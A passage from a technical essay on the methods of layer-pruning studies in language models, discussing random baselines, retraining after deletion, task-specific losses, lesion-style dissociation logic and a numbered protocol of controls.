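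The random vectors also have to be realistic. A vector in a random direction may mostly affect parts of the stream that later layers don't use, which would make the real intervention look unusually harmful by comparison. Differences between streams from unrelated texts, rescaled to the right length, are a fairer baseline.

Patrawala and colleagues show how much the choice of chance baseline can matter. If the baseline is pairs of 4,096-number vectors with independent random directions, a cosine below −0.1 is about six standard deviations from the average. When the researchers instead drew the vectors independently from each layer's real updates, a typical opposing pair still stood out, but by only about three standard deviations.

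When the intervention removes several layers, the comparison should remove the same number of randomly chosen layers from a similar range of depths. It should also be repeated with many random sets, whereas Garcia used only one for each number of layers.

### Brief retraining

Retraining a model after deleting layers can help show whether the damage came from lost computation or from a mismatch between the remaining layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed blocks of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose blocks whose input and output pointed in similar directions, then retrained the models on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a step they call healing.

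Once enough layers were missing, the error in predicting the next token jumped to the level of guessing. After healing, a short period of further training, the error instead rose slowly and steadily with the number of missing layers. The model could therefore regain the ability to predict text with much less training than it had originally needed, because the remaining layers could adapt to each other or learn to do some of the missing work.

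That second possibility limits what recovery can show about the original network. The same limit applies to the fine-tuned parallel layers of Zou and colleagues. Recovery also depends on the training data. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them. For one Llama model, replacing the answers in a standard dataset with the intact model's own answers raised average retention on multiple-choice tests by 25.9 percentage points, to 91.4 per cent of the original score.

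Failure to recover is more informative when the training suits the task. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of three pruned models on GSM8K solutions, again written by the intact models.

| Model | Intact | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral | 46.1% | 11.3% |

So the missing layers supplied something that this retraining couldn't replace. It might have been a long sequence of steps, or it might have been capacity, since the pruned models also had fewer weights. As controls, researchers should give the same retraining to the intact model and to models with randomly chosen layers missing.

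### Losses behind a good average

A pruned model's average next-token error can look healthy even if the model has completely lost an ability. After healing, the error of Gromov and colleagues' models rose smoothly past the point where their MMLU scores fell suddenly to chance. The scores fell when about half the layers were removed from Llama 2 models, 35 per cent from Mistral 7B and only 20 per cent from the Qwen models.

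Scores on different tasks also drop after different numbers of layers are removed. Removing up to roughly half the layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did not collapse its scores on MMLU or on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but removing any layers harmed its performance on GSM8K and HellaSwag. Gromov and colleagues conclude that shallow layers probably store knowledge and that deeper ones are important for reasoning. They count HellaSwag as a reasoning task, whereas the study that compared Llama 2's layers to painters treated it as a semantic task and found it comparatively robust. Labels such as "reasoning" and "semantic" are too loose for these results to establish what the deep layers do.

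In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) also infer from successful pruning that layers are highly redundant. Their Block Influence score measures how much a layer changes its input, and they remove the layers with the lowest scores. The score has the same weakness as other similarity measures, since a small change may be essential to one task and irrelevant to most others.

Shrestha and colleagues used this score to remove a quarter of a Llama model's layers and then retrained it. The model kept nearly 90 per cent of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4 per cent on tasks that required written answers. Guessing explains part of that gap. If a model's score on two-choice questions, where guessing gets 50 per cent, falls from 70 to 63 per cent, the model keeps 90 per cent of its raw score but only 65 per cent of its advantage over guessing. Guessing adds almost nothing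 to a score on GSM8K, which requires written answers, so the raw percentages aren't comparable.

Specific failures are clearer evidence than perplexity. Removing layer 23 from a Qwen model sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced brackets. Removing layer 24 from a Mistral model made it ramble after giving a valid answer, without lowering its task scores. Both problems would be hard to recognise from perplexity.

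Extra training doesn't necessarily remove such deficits. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a published model that kept half of Llama 3.1 8B's layers and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9 per cent on GSM8K, about half the score of the model they compared it with. They consider this result only suggestive, because Minitron's makers pruned and trained it differently.

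*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that whether a layer is redundant depends on the text used to test it and the measure of damage, as well as on the model itself, so changing the text or the measure can change which layers are removable. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), Kim and colleagues (2026) found such changes in Llama and Qwen models. Anyone who calls a layer redundant therefore needs to specify the texts and the measure used.

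### From damage to function

Pruning studies often use the logic of lesion research, which infers what a part of the brain does from the abilities people lose when it is damaged. In a single dissociation, an injury impairs one ability and spares another. A double dissociation also requires a different injury that impairs the second ability and spares the first.

A single dissociation may mean only that one task is more fragile. Suppose arithmetic and summarising depend on the same general capacity, but arithmetic needs 90 per cent of it and summarising only 30. A deletion that leaves 60 per cent will ruin arithmetic and spare summarising, even if no layer specialises in either. A double dissociation rules out this explanation, because no level of one shared capacity could ruin summarising while sparing arithmetic.

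Most of the evidence from layer deletion consists of single dissociations. Mathematics and programming decline while summaries remain good, but few experiments have found a layer whose deletion has the opposite effect. In Shrestha and colleagues' results, some deletions in Qwen and Llama damaged mathematics but left the text fluent, while the Mistral deletion made the text rambling without lowering task scores. This resembles a double dissociation, but a double dissociation requires both effects to occur within one network, and these occurred in different models.

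*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) finds that Qwen models consistently do worse at mathematics without layer 23, and Llama models without layers 15 and 18. The same layers remained critical after further training. The paper concludes that mathematical reasoning is concentrated in a few layers. But removing layer 23 also caused bracket errors in Shrestha and colleagues' Qwen model. If the two papers number layers the same way, layer 23 may do something more general, such as tracking open operations.

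*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) makes a similar inference. It removes layers and identifies those whose removal causes the largest losses on two sets of mathematical problems as a functional region for reasoning. Without a comparison task equally sensitive to damage, that region could simply contain the layers whose removal is most disruptive on any task.

Even a double dissociation can suggest functions that don't exist. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a simulated computer chip, whose workings engineers understand completely. When they disabled single transistors while the chip ran three video games, some transistors were necessary for only one game. Each transistor performs a tiny electrical operation that has nothing to do with a particular game, and a game fails if its program needs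 that operation. The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game required, but someone reasoning from the lesions alone would wrongly conclude that some transistors were specialized for Donkey Kong or Space Invaders.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) describes the same problem using an older example by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. If removing a transistor makes a radio buzz, the transistor was necessary for the normal sound. To find out what the transistor did, an engineer would trace the circuit. The equivalent for a neural network is to identify what a layer reads, what it writes and which later layers use the result.

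The amount of damage doesn't show whether a network is modular. Deleting a specialised module may do no harm if the network has another copy of it. Removing a radio's battery silences every station, even though the battery is a separate part with one job. Similarly, deleting the first layer of a language model ruins everything the model does, but that layer could still be a separate part with one job.

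### A protocol of controls

These controls would address the main errors:

1. Report the length of each layer's update relative to the stream, and compare layers for which this ratio is similar.
2. Repeat deletions with mean and resampled updates, and with an optimal constant if possible.
3. Compare every deletion or swap with many random interventions of the same size at the same depth.
4. Measure the damage with later updates and the final normalisation factor held fixed as well as with them free to change.
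5. Delete layers together as well as singly, and report replacement and interchange separately, because damage can compound and the two tests can disagree.
6. Retrain the altered network briefly, and give the intact network and randomly pruned ones the same training.
7. Report each task separately, subtract the score for guessing, and include tasks that require written answers. Use different text to choose the layers and to test the result.
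8. Look for a double dissociation within one network before assigning functions to layers, then check the proposed function by tracing what the layers read and write.
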